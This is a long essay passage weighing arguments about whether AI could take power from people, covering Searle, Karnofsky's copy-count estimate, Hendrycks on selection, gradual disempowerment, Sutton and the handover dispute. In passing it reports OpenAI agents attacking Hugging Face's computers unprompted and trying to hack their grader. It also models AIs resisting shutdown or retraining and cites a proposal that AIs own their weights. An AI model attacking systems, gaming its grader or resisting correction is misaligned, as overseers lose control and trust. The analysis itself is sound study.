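Adding researchers may also achieve less than one would expect from their number. In the reading group's discussion, one participant pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000, and he concluded that extra scientists now add almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and that nobody would expect a scientific community as small as that of the 1700s to match today's rate of progress. These replies are more convincing than his claim,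 but they also imply that two million more researchers would make far fewer discoveries than they would have at the old rate per scientist.

Copies also share blind spots, as a critic pointed out in the debate over the intelligence explosion. Suppose a skilled reviewer misses a certain kind of fault one time in ten. Three such reviewers working independently would all miss it only one time in a thousand. Three copies that miss exactly the same cases would let it through one time in ten, and so would 100,000 copies. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because their owners can give them different instructions and information. But an opponent who discovers a blind spot could still use it against all of them at once.

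Two million workers would be an enormous advantage for a company, but the world has about five billion people of working age, 2,500 times as many. Karnofsky argues that the number of AI workers could grow much larger. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running it takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

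His result depends on a human-level system needing far more computing power to train than to run. If running it took a hundred times as much computing power as he assumes, the same total would support about three million copies, still more than the US armed forces. Running copies faster also reduces their number, because a copy that works 20 times as fast needs roughly 20 times the computing power. The same total would then support 15 million copies instead of 300 million.

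Karnofsky compares the danger to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He leaves aside why AI systems would attempt this, and assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate against humanity. Without that assumption, the copies work for whoever runs them. A company with two million tireless AI workers has gained power over its competitors, and perhaps over its government, but the AI workers have not taken over from the company.

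### The objection that imitation is not understanding

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions and the ones he hands out are answers. If the rules are good enough, people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand anything either, because it has nothing he lacks in the room.

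Some critics answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know that a story was about hamburgers. Critics can insist that his head would then contain a second system that does know. Searle says they assume what they need to prove, because their only evidence for this second system is that the answers are good. Turing had already defended that kind of evidence in 1950. He pointed out that nobody can feel another person's thoughts, and that people rely instead on "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

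Who is right about the Chinese room hardly matters to the question of takeover, because Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a human's. Still, he thought his argument made superintelligence less frightening. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, he accepted that behaviour is enough for flying aeroplanes or winning at chess, but argued that a machine could destroy humanity out of malice only if the malice was real, which would require consciousness. Bill Hibbard replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) that Searle was wrong, because the danger lies in what machines do.

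MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) uses one of Searle's examples against him. Searle had denied that the chess computer Deep Blue literally played chess when it beat Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of the board or anything else. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue controls. Anyone trapped there would care how good its moves were and have no reason to care whether it counted as a chess player. Bostrom's argument also relies on planning ability, and he says in a footnote that whether a machine has "true intentionality" (Searle's term for thoughts that are really about something) seems irrelevant to his concerns.

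MIRI also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012. The example shows that a program can do great damage without any motive or understanding. It is weak evidence about takeover, though, because the software could not keep control once people noticed.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She thinks the word teaches people to undervalue what matters most about being human. She may well be right, but that does not make the machines less powerful. Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting unpredictable AI into critical infrastructure and defence systems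 is dangerous. If a fast problem-solver lacks empathy and moral intelligence, that is more reason to worry about giving it authority.

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related complaint about Hinton, writing that AI researchers are creating "interactive fiction" rather than beings, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*. Lichtenberg comments that if Hinton is wrong about this, much of the urgency disappears. But that would be true only if the fiction had no effects in the real world. A language model playing the role of a company's treasurer can make real payments if the company connects it to its bank account.

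### The objection that machines cannot match human performance

Unlike Searle, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that AI equal to human intelligence is "for mathematical reasons impossible". *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out the first edition's argument step by step. In their account, the brain is a complex system, meaning roughly that its behaviour depends on its whole history and does not average out over time. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate this system in software. That requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do, and no such model of a complex system is possible. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines will never match people, and so will never rule them.

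If Landgrebe and Smith are right, the argument from imitation fails at the start, and so does the argument that a superintelligence would seize control. Rapaport objects that they show at most that today's mathematics cannot model human intelligence, and do not prove that no other kind of model could exist. He also doubts that emulating the brain is necessary. An emulation copies the internal process in detail, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same results, by any method. For example, Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of a mathematical proof from self-driving cars, but human drivers do not meet that standard, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough.

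Language models support Rapaport on this point. Developers trained them to predict text without first writing down equations for the human brain, and the resulting systems can converse, write programs and do mathematics. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton was delighted in May 2026 when an AI proved a result from the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. These successes show that a machine can perform at a high level without a predictive model of the brain, but finding out whether machines can match people at everything would take experiments that compare the two directly.

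Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, argue that the comparison between people and machines is badly defined. They use "emulate" for matching or exceeding human ability in general and "simulate" for imitating it with limited success, and they prove that no finite test can establish that a machine emulates people. Suppose an examiner questions a machine and declares that it computes a certain function correctly. The examiner has asked only finitely many questions, so at least one question was never asked. Another machine could match the first on every question the examiner asked but get that one wrong. The examiner would approve it too, and would be mistaken.

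This rules out certainty about people too. No job interview can prove that a candidate will never make a mistake, but employers still hire people. Maguire and colleagues accept that a well-chosen test can justify high confidence in someone's abilities.

Maguire and colleagues add that humanity as a whole always stays ahead of its machines, because people keep building better ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best human Go players, and within two years its developers had built AlphaGo Zero, which beat the original program by 100 games to 0. Maguire and colleagues infer that humanity has knowledge of Go that its programs lack. That inference holds only while people make the improvements, because improvements made by AI systems would not be evidence of what humanity knows.

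"Understanding" can also mean the ability to cope with situations unlike any in the training data. A machine without this ability would fail when its circumstances changed, which would make takeover much less likely. MIRI concedes that human-level planning might also require something like consciousness. But either shortfall would show in what the machine could do, so the takeover argument still depends on performance. A machine trying to take over needs plans that keep working when people resist. To displace workers, it only has to do each job well and cheaply enough for employers to prefer it. Maguire and colleagues consider it meaningless to ask whether machines will surpass humanity, but sensible to ask how soon they will replace truck drivers. They point out that a machine can replace a truck driver without emulating one.

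## The case that humans would lose power without a revolt

When a machine replaces a truck driver, only that driver loses the power to hold up a delivery by refusing to work. The case for displacement is that similar losses across every kind of work would leave people unable to make companies and governments serve them. Samuel Butler described the economic side of this in 1872. Modern versions of the argument explain why the process might continue until people had no influence left, even without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in ability.

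### Competition as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made an evolutionary version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection works on any population, with or without genes, whose members differ, pass on their characteristics and leave unequal numbers of successors. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and make more of whatever sells. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that take over human roles, gain influence, and deceive people when that gives them an advantage.

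Suppose one firm's AI purchasing agent asks a manager to approve every order, while a rival's agent orders without waiting for approval. The rival gets better prices, so other firms copy it. After a few years no firm in the industry requires approval, although nobody decided that managers should lose control of purchasing.

Selection favours whatever the environment rewards, however, and for now that environment is mostly people. Breeders have selected dogs for thousands of years, and dogs mostly do what people want. AI systems that compete for human buyers should likewise become better at pleasing them, though buyers who cannot detect deception may reward it. The comparison fails once AI systems decide which other systems to buy, copy or train. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as settled, and he recommends giving AI systems better motives, restricting what they can do and building institutions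 that reward cooperation.

A small advantage is enough for this kind of selection if it lasts. Suppose firms run by AI have 1 percent of a market, firms run by people have the other 99 percent, and the ratio of AI-run to human-run sales rises by 10 percent in each period. After n periods the ratio is

(1/99) × 1.1^n

The two groups are equal when 1.1^n = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 periods.

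| Periods elapsed | Share of the market held by AI-run firms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

If a period is three months, AI-run firms have half the market after twelve years, but for the first six they look like a minor part of it. Human-run firms need not lose any sales for this to happen. If their sales stay constant while AI-run firms' sales grow by 10 percent a period, the market almost doubles over the 48 periods.

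The result depends heavily on the advantage staying constant. With an advantage of 2 percent instead of 10, AI-run firms need 232 periods to reach half the market. If a third of customers insist on dealing with people, AI-run firms can never get more than two-thirds of the market, and a legal limit would cap their share wherever legislators set it. Market share is also different from power, because a company managed entirely by AI can still have human shareholders who take the profits and can replace the management.

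### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from markets to the whole of society. It points out that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because these systems depend on people. Employers need workers, and shops need customers with wages to spend. Songs, beliefs and political movements spread only if people pass them on. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers.

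Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI takes over this work, it weakens both the control people exercise deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and the influence they have simply because others depend on them. These losses can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can spend their profits on lobbying for favorable laws and on AI-written media that makes those laws popular.

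Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now leads a team at OpenAI that studies the future of institutions, makes the same point about the state in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He observes that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, both to staff the army and the bureaucracy and to pay the taxes that funded them. Autonomous weapons could let a government use force without willing soldiers, and it could tax the output of data centres instead of wages. Ball concludes that ordinary people might then have little or no part in the bargain that political power depends on.

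States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many need little tax money from their citizens and give them little say in government in return. But Norway is both rich in oil and democratic, and one common explanation is that it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. If that explanation is right, what people do before AI makes their work unnecessary could matter a great deal.

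People might also lose the ability to follow what is happening. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters who cannot tell what a policy does cannot use their votes to get what they want, even if they keep the right to vote.

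### Ownership, votes, law and wages

One objection is that if AI does all the work, the people who own it will get the income and can tell it what to do. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replies that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly failed to share in the enormous new wealth that industry created. Ownership is also a legal claim, so it protects people only as long as courts and police enforce it.

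The objection does show that displacement could stop short of a takeover. If a few hundred shareholders keep real control of the machines, most people have lost power to other people. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines a danger like this, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls it a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Displacement would become a takeover only if the owners lost control too, perhaps because they could no longer understand or overrule the systems that managed their property.

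Voters could use elections to keep their influence, for example by taxing AI companies or reserving certain jobs for people. Ball answers that people can lose power even while they continue to vote. A government obeys an election result partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers might refuse to cooperate if it did not, and a government that needs none of them can ignore the result more safely. This reply is strong for a late stage, when machines already do most of the work, but much weaker for the present, when voters still have all their old means of pressure and could use them to pass laws that protect their influence.

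Such laws could require a human judge, officer or company director to make the final decision. But an official who must approve 400 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read the file, let alone disagree with the draft. The AI would in effect be making the decisions, even though a human still held the post. A law could also limit the number of cases, but this would make government slower and more expensive, which is harder to accept when firms and states are competing with each other.

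Economists also object that, by the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can draft 100 contracts or make 20 home-care visits, and a person can draft one contract or make one visit. For each visit, the robot gives up five contracts it could have drafted, while the person gives up only one. More gets done if the robot drafts contracts and the person makes visits, so the person still has a job.

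Comparative advantage does not guarantee that the job will pay enough to live on. Nobody will pay a person more for a visit than the robot would cost, and the robot can make 20 visits in an hour. The person can therefore earn at most $20 a visit if an hour of the robot's time costs $400, and at most $2 if it costs $40. This means comparative advantage protects wages only while robots and computing power remain scarce and expensive. It protects bargaining power even less, because a strike puts little pressure on employers who can replace the strikers with robots for $2 a visit.

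So far, AI has displaced people more slowly than many expected. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball argued that anyone who expected displacement five or ten years ago would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is now, if told what today's systems can do. This is good evidence that employers take time to adopt a new ability. It is weaker evidence about where the process ends, since the AI-run firms in the market example have only 9 percent of the market after 24 periods but 91 percent after 72. Ball also conceded that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberal society may have to be abandoned.

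Displacement is a serious danger because it can happen in steps, none of which has to look like a serious mistake at the time. Those steps also make it hard to call inevitable, since people could tax, limit or forbid what is happening at each one. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people and that concentrated power may be the default, but denies that this determines what happens to society.

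### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton argues that succession to AI is inevitable from four premises: humanity has no single authority, researchers will come to understand intelligence, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings gain power. The premises leave open how the machines would gain power, so the argument covers displacement, handover and seizure.

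Sutton is right that nobody speaks for humanity, but stopping a technology requires agreement only among those who could build it. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined, without a world government. Manufacturers had affordable substitutes for those chemicals, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute. Agreement on AI would therefore be much harder, but the lack of a single authority does not make it impossible.

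Researchers will probably understand intelligence eventually, since brains are physical objects they can study. Developers may not have to wait for that, because training already produces capable systems that nobody fully understands. Sutton doubts that language models are the right starting point. He told Patel that they mimic people and have no real goals, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace these models.

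This premise makes a bad outcome less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster because people do not understand what they are building. People who understood how intelligence works would have a better chance of building machines that left them in charge.

Human-level ability doesn't look like a natural stopping point, and machines have already passed it in chess, Go and some kinds of mathematics. But whether researchers keep going depends partly on policy. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they may never accept a limit that requires them to give up much. Still, anyone arguing for inevitability has to show that nobody will impose a limit.

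The premise about power is the weakest. Humans came to dominate other animals largely through intelligence, but the cleverest people seldom rule other people, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it. Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so by his definition a more intelligent system is better at achieving its goals. It gains power over people only if its goals require that, or if people give it power for their own reasons.

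Even someone who finds each of the four premises very likely has reason to be unsure of the conclusion. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent.

Sutton also welcomes succession. He told Patel that people should be proud of creating designed intelligence, which he sees as a new stage in the history of the universe after stars, planets and life. This value judgement does not support his prediction, since someone could be certain of succession and still dread it. The two can still influence each other, because a person who welcomes an outcome has little reason to look for ways to prevent it.

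Some people welcome a far more extreme outcome than Sutton does. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that treats human extinction as a fulfilment of humanity's purpose. In this view, humans are a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Teslo does not think this view is common.

### The dispute over handover

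Teslo, a writer who had just moved to San Francisco, found another view much more common there. She calls it "handoverism", the idea that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no other option once it existed. He still considered AI rule much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die.

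She also discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who gives a more positive reason. If people built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction, and humanity's, than keep giving it orders. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under its rule, or when most of humanity would have consented to being ruled by it.

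Ball had criticised the same attitude in his October 2026 lecture. In *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), the version OpenAI published on November 18, he presents the argument as his own and not the company's. He said that people in the AI industry have largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly runs companies and governments. They agree on it, he said, "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and not because they think it good. Besides citing the evidence from employment, he argued that people can choose to use AI to extend their own abilities. He also complained that the industry has no positive vision of what human institutions could become.

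On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded on X to the announcement that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from its model, Claude. Wang wrote that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes passages in which he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He also wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

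Wang's claim was conditional, though many readers took it as an announcement of doom. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang had criticised people in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and that he added after the backlash that "this path is not inevitable". Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models for months as evidence that leaders can choose, but such a delay is weak evidence that companies would accept a permanent limit.

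Three days later, the news site Axios connected the dispute to Anthropic. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees there believe people will end up giving authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases this is right if done safely. Their reasoning begins with self-driving cars. Once machines have a better safety record than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. Similarly, they argue, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills relied on unnamed sources for the employees' views and reported that rival executives were criticising these views. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

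Altman, one of the critics, had said earlier in November that a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if people must give up all control over the future to get it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). His reason is that people should have agency over the future, whatever benefits a machine could offer them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the day the Axios report appeared. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for greater efficiency or safety. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, in which even a dictator's ability to make decisions more efficiently would not justify giving up self-government. Amodei opposes letting AI govern,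 but he has mixed views on letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, that he supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Most of the remarks that Mills collected fit Mowshowitz's reading better. For example, Amodei said that society should turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well. One remark fits the denial less easily because it gives AI a role close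 to governing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people.

The argument for displacement also shows a weakness in Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks. A ministry's work consists of tasks such as drafting rules, assessing claims and forecasting costs. If AI does all of them from start to finish, the minister still governs in name but depends on AI for every fact and option. Anthropic itself faces a version of this problem. The Straits Times notes that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei says it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he has not said where the line should be.

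### Whether a chosen handover can be inevitable

People can make a choice freely and still be almost certain to make it. For example, nearly everyone with a fatal illness would accept a safe cure without being forced. A voluntary handover of power to superintelligence could be almost certain too, if the case for it were equally clear.

The case for handing government to machines is less clear than the case for self-driving cars. Almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but people disagree deeply about what a good government should aim for. No machine has a record of running a civilisation that they could inspect. A city that regrets admitting driverless cars can ban them again, but a lasting handover of government would be irreversible, because people who could take the authority back whenever they liked would only have delegated a job and kept control.

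Mowshowitz's stronger argument is that every plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent machines is either as bad as handover or too unstable to last. Boaz Barak, for example, proposes using monitoring and well-aligned AIs to keep badly aligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids handover without being worse.

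If Mowshowitz is right, handover is the best option left once superintelligence exists. People could still refuse it and end up with something worse. His argument also does not show that superintelligence is inevitable. The employee who spoke to Teslo assumed it was when he said that it could no longer be stopped.

That assumption may be true of each company on its own. Teslo has said that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves. But a government could stop all the companies in its territory at once, so the companies' inability to stop doesn't mean that humanity can't stop them. The government might also have public support, since Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular outside the circles that favour it. If companies went ahead anyway and the public had no way to refuse, a few people would have made the handover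 and everyone else would have lost control against their wishes.

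## The case that the outcome depends on human choices and institutions

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fullest case that people will decide how much power AI gets. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies despite how much both have changed society, and they object to treating it as "a separate species" with plans of its own. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat the technology.

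This argument separates capability from power. Capability is what a system can do if someone lets it, and power is what it is in a position to change. Suppose a model can write flawless payment instructions, but the company's bank also requires a code from an employee's phone. The model cannot move any money without the code, and getting better at accounting would not give it the code. It might get better at tricking the employee into sharing it, though, so the bank needs a safeguard that persuasion cannot defeat.

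Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to recursive self-improvement in a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many limits on what AI can do to the world lie outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They write that the limits are external "and should be", so the claim is partly a recommendation. The company would remove that limit if it also gave its AI agent the phone.

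Narayanan and Kapoor also expect change to be slow. The law journal Jotwell illustrates their reasoning with an example from legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks arise when people put a system to use, which gives companies, courts and regulators many chances to intervene.

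Their evidence on how technology spreads dates from 2025. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

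Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first solving alignment. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a process when something looks wrong, and "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer many overlapping defences to keeping AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate too much power and a single failure could be disastrous.

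This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence turns into control by itself. It works less well for the AI companies, which use their own technology and don't have to persuade another business to adopt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if self-improvement happened.

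AI systems can also cause harm before anyone puts them to use. Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face's computers without being asked. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance, which suggests that OpenAI was still testing them. A regulator who inspects finished products would have been too late to prevent the attack.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude superintelligence from their account of how people and AI will divide the work, because they consider the concept incoherent as usually defined. But a system far more capable than the best humans is at least a coherent idea. Against such a system, people would depend on the external limits and on institutions that may by then rely on AI.

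### Rights and contracts for AI systems

Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to restrict AI systems. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want institutions to give AI systems something to lose as well. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that, to make people safer, future AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They do not claim that the AIs would be conscious or deserve these rights.

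Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company has strong reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, since a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. A system that pursues its own goals has strong reason to resist, and to expect the police and the government to help the company. They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while an AI attack is anything that might stop people from pursuing their own goals. Each cell of the table lists the humans' payoff first.

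| Before enforceable contracts | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs do not attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for humans whatever the AIs do, and the same is true for the AIs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

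Some obvious remedies fail. Threatening to punish an AI does little to deter it if it already expects its owner to delete it. A legal right not to be shut down is hard to trust, because people could withdraw it later, and it helps the AI only at humans' expense. The two sides could sign a contract not to attack each other, but after an attack there might be no courts left to enforce it and nobody left to sue.

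Salib and Goldstein propose small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. Courts can enforce a deal of that size. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade, and trading can continue as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

| After enforceable contracts | AIs attack | AIs deliver |
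|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans pay** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With contracts, peace is stable, because a side that expects the other to keep trading does best by trading too. Salib and Goldstein also write that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does, but their table does not support this. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack is also stable. Contracts therefore make peace rational, which it was not before, but only for a side that trusts the other to keep trading.

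How much trust it takes depends on what trade is worth. Let V be the value of lasting trade to each side, and p the probability that the other side will trade rather than attack. Trading is the better choice if

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or p > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

If V is 6,000, each side has to believe the other is more likely than not to keep the peace. If V is 14,000, a 10 percent chance is enough.

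The value of trade also has a ceiling if people or AIs care less about later gains than about earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave this out, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth a fixed fraction d of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, reaching that total would require both sides to discount the future by less than about 20 percent a year. That figure is only illustrative, because the payoffs are. The main difficulty is an AI that expects to need nothing from people in two years, because any trades after that would be worth nothing to it.

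Salib and Goldstein apply the model only to AIs of moderate power, for which a war with humanity would be a gamble, and not to systems that could reliably win one. They hope that comparative advantage would keep even much more capable AIs in the moderate group. For example, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers so that it could devote its own effort to the search. Like human wages, this arrangement depends on computing power and robots remaining scarce.

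Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade reduces violence. A review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the European powers traded heavily with one another before going to war in 1914, and all these cases involve people of roughly equal ability.

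Giving AIs rights could also speed up displacement. An AI that can own property can gradually accumulate it through contracts until it owns most of what people depend on. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away, just as nobody can take away a person's right to bodily integrity. This protection would make displacement harder to reverse.

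*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to keep rights compatible with shutdown. It treats the danger posed by an AI as a conflict of rights, to be resolved by due process, as courts resolve conflicts between human rights. It concedes that a system without rights is legally simpler to turn off, but suggests that such a system may also be less inclined to cooperate. This trade-off gets worse the faster a system can act. A week-long court hearing is no use against a system that can copy itself across the internet in an hour, so the law would have to let people switch the system off first and hold the hearing afterwards.

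### Whether anyone has to build superintelligence

Salib and Goldstein mention a simpler remedy, which is for the law to forbid dangerous AIs until someone knows how to make them safe. They say this might be wise if it were feasible, but they don't pursue it. Superintelligence will not appear unless companies buy the chips, investors fund them, utilities supply the power and engineers do the work. Any of them could refuse, or a government could stop them.

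Money is one reason AI companies might not want to stop at today's abilities. But Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that much of the value still to come from AI lies in putting existing systems to use. Many businesses prefer small, cheap models to the most advanced ones, and cannot yet work out how to fit even basic AI into their work. Olson thinks Anthropic could be extremely valuable if it solved this problem for its customers. She may be right about the profits, but a company that stopped would soon be competing with companies that had not.

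Medicine is a better reason to continue. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who wants to stop has to argue either that less capable systems could produce the cures or that the cures can wait. Waiting could mean that people who are dying now miss a cure that would have saved them. But this is an argument that people should choose to build superintelligence, which presupposes that they can choose not to.

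### Racing and the precedents of restraint

The usual argument that people have no choice is Vernor Vinge's point that whoever stops only lets someone else build superintelligence first. Versions of this argument are now common at AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first.

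The racing argument is hard to reconcile with the prediction that superintelligence would take over. If superintelligence would escape its builder's control, a government would gain nothing by building it before its rivals, and should want everyone to stop, including itself. Racing makes sense only for governments that expect to keep control. The danger is that one government is wrongly confident that it can, or that each suspects the other of being confident.

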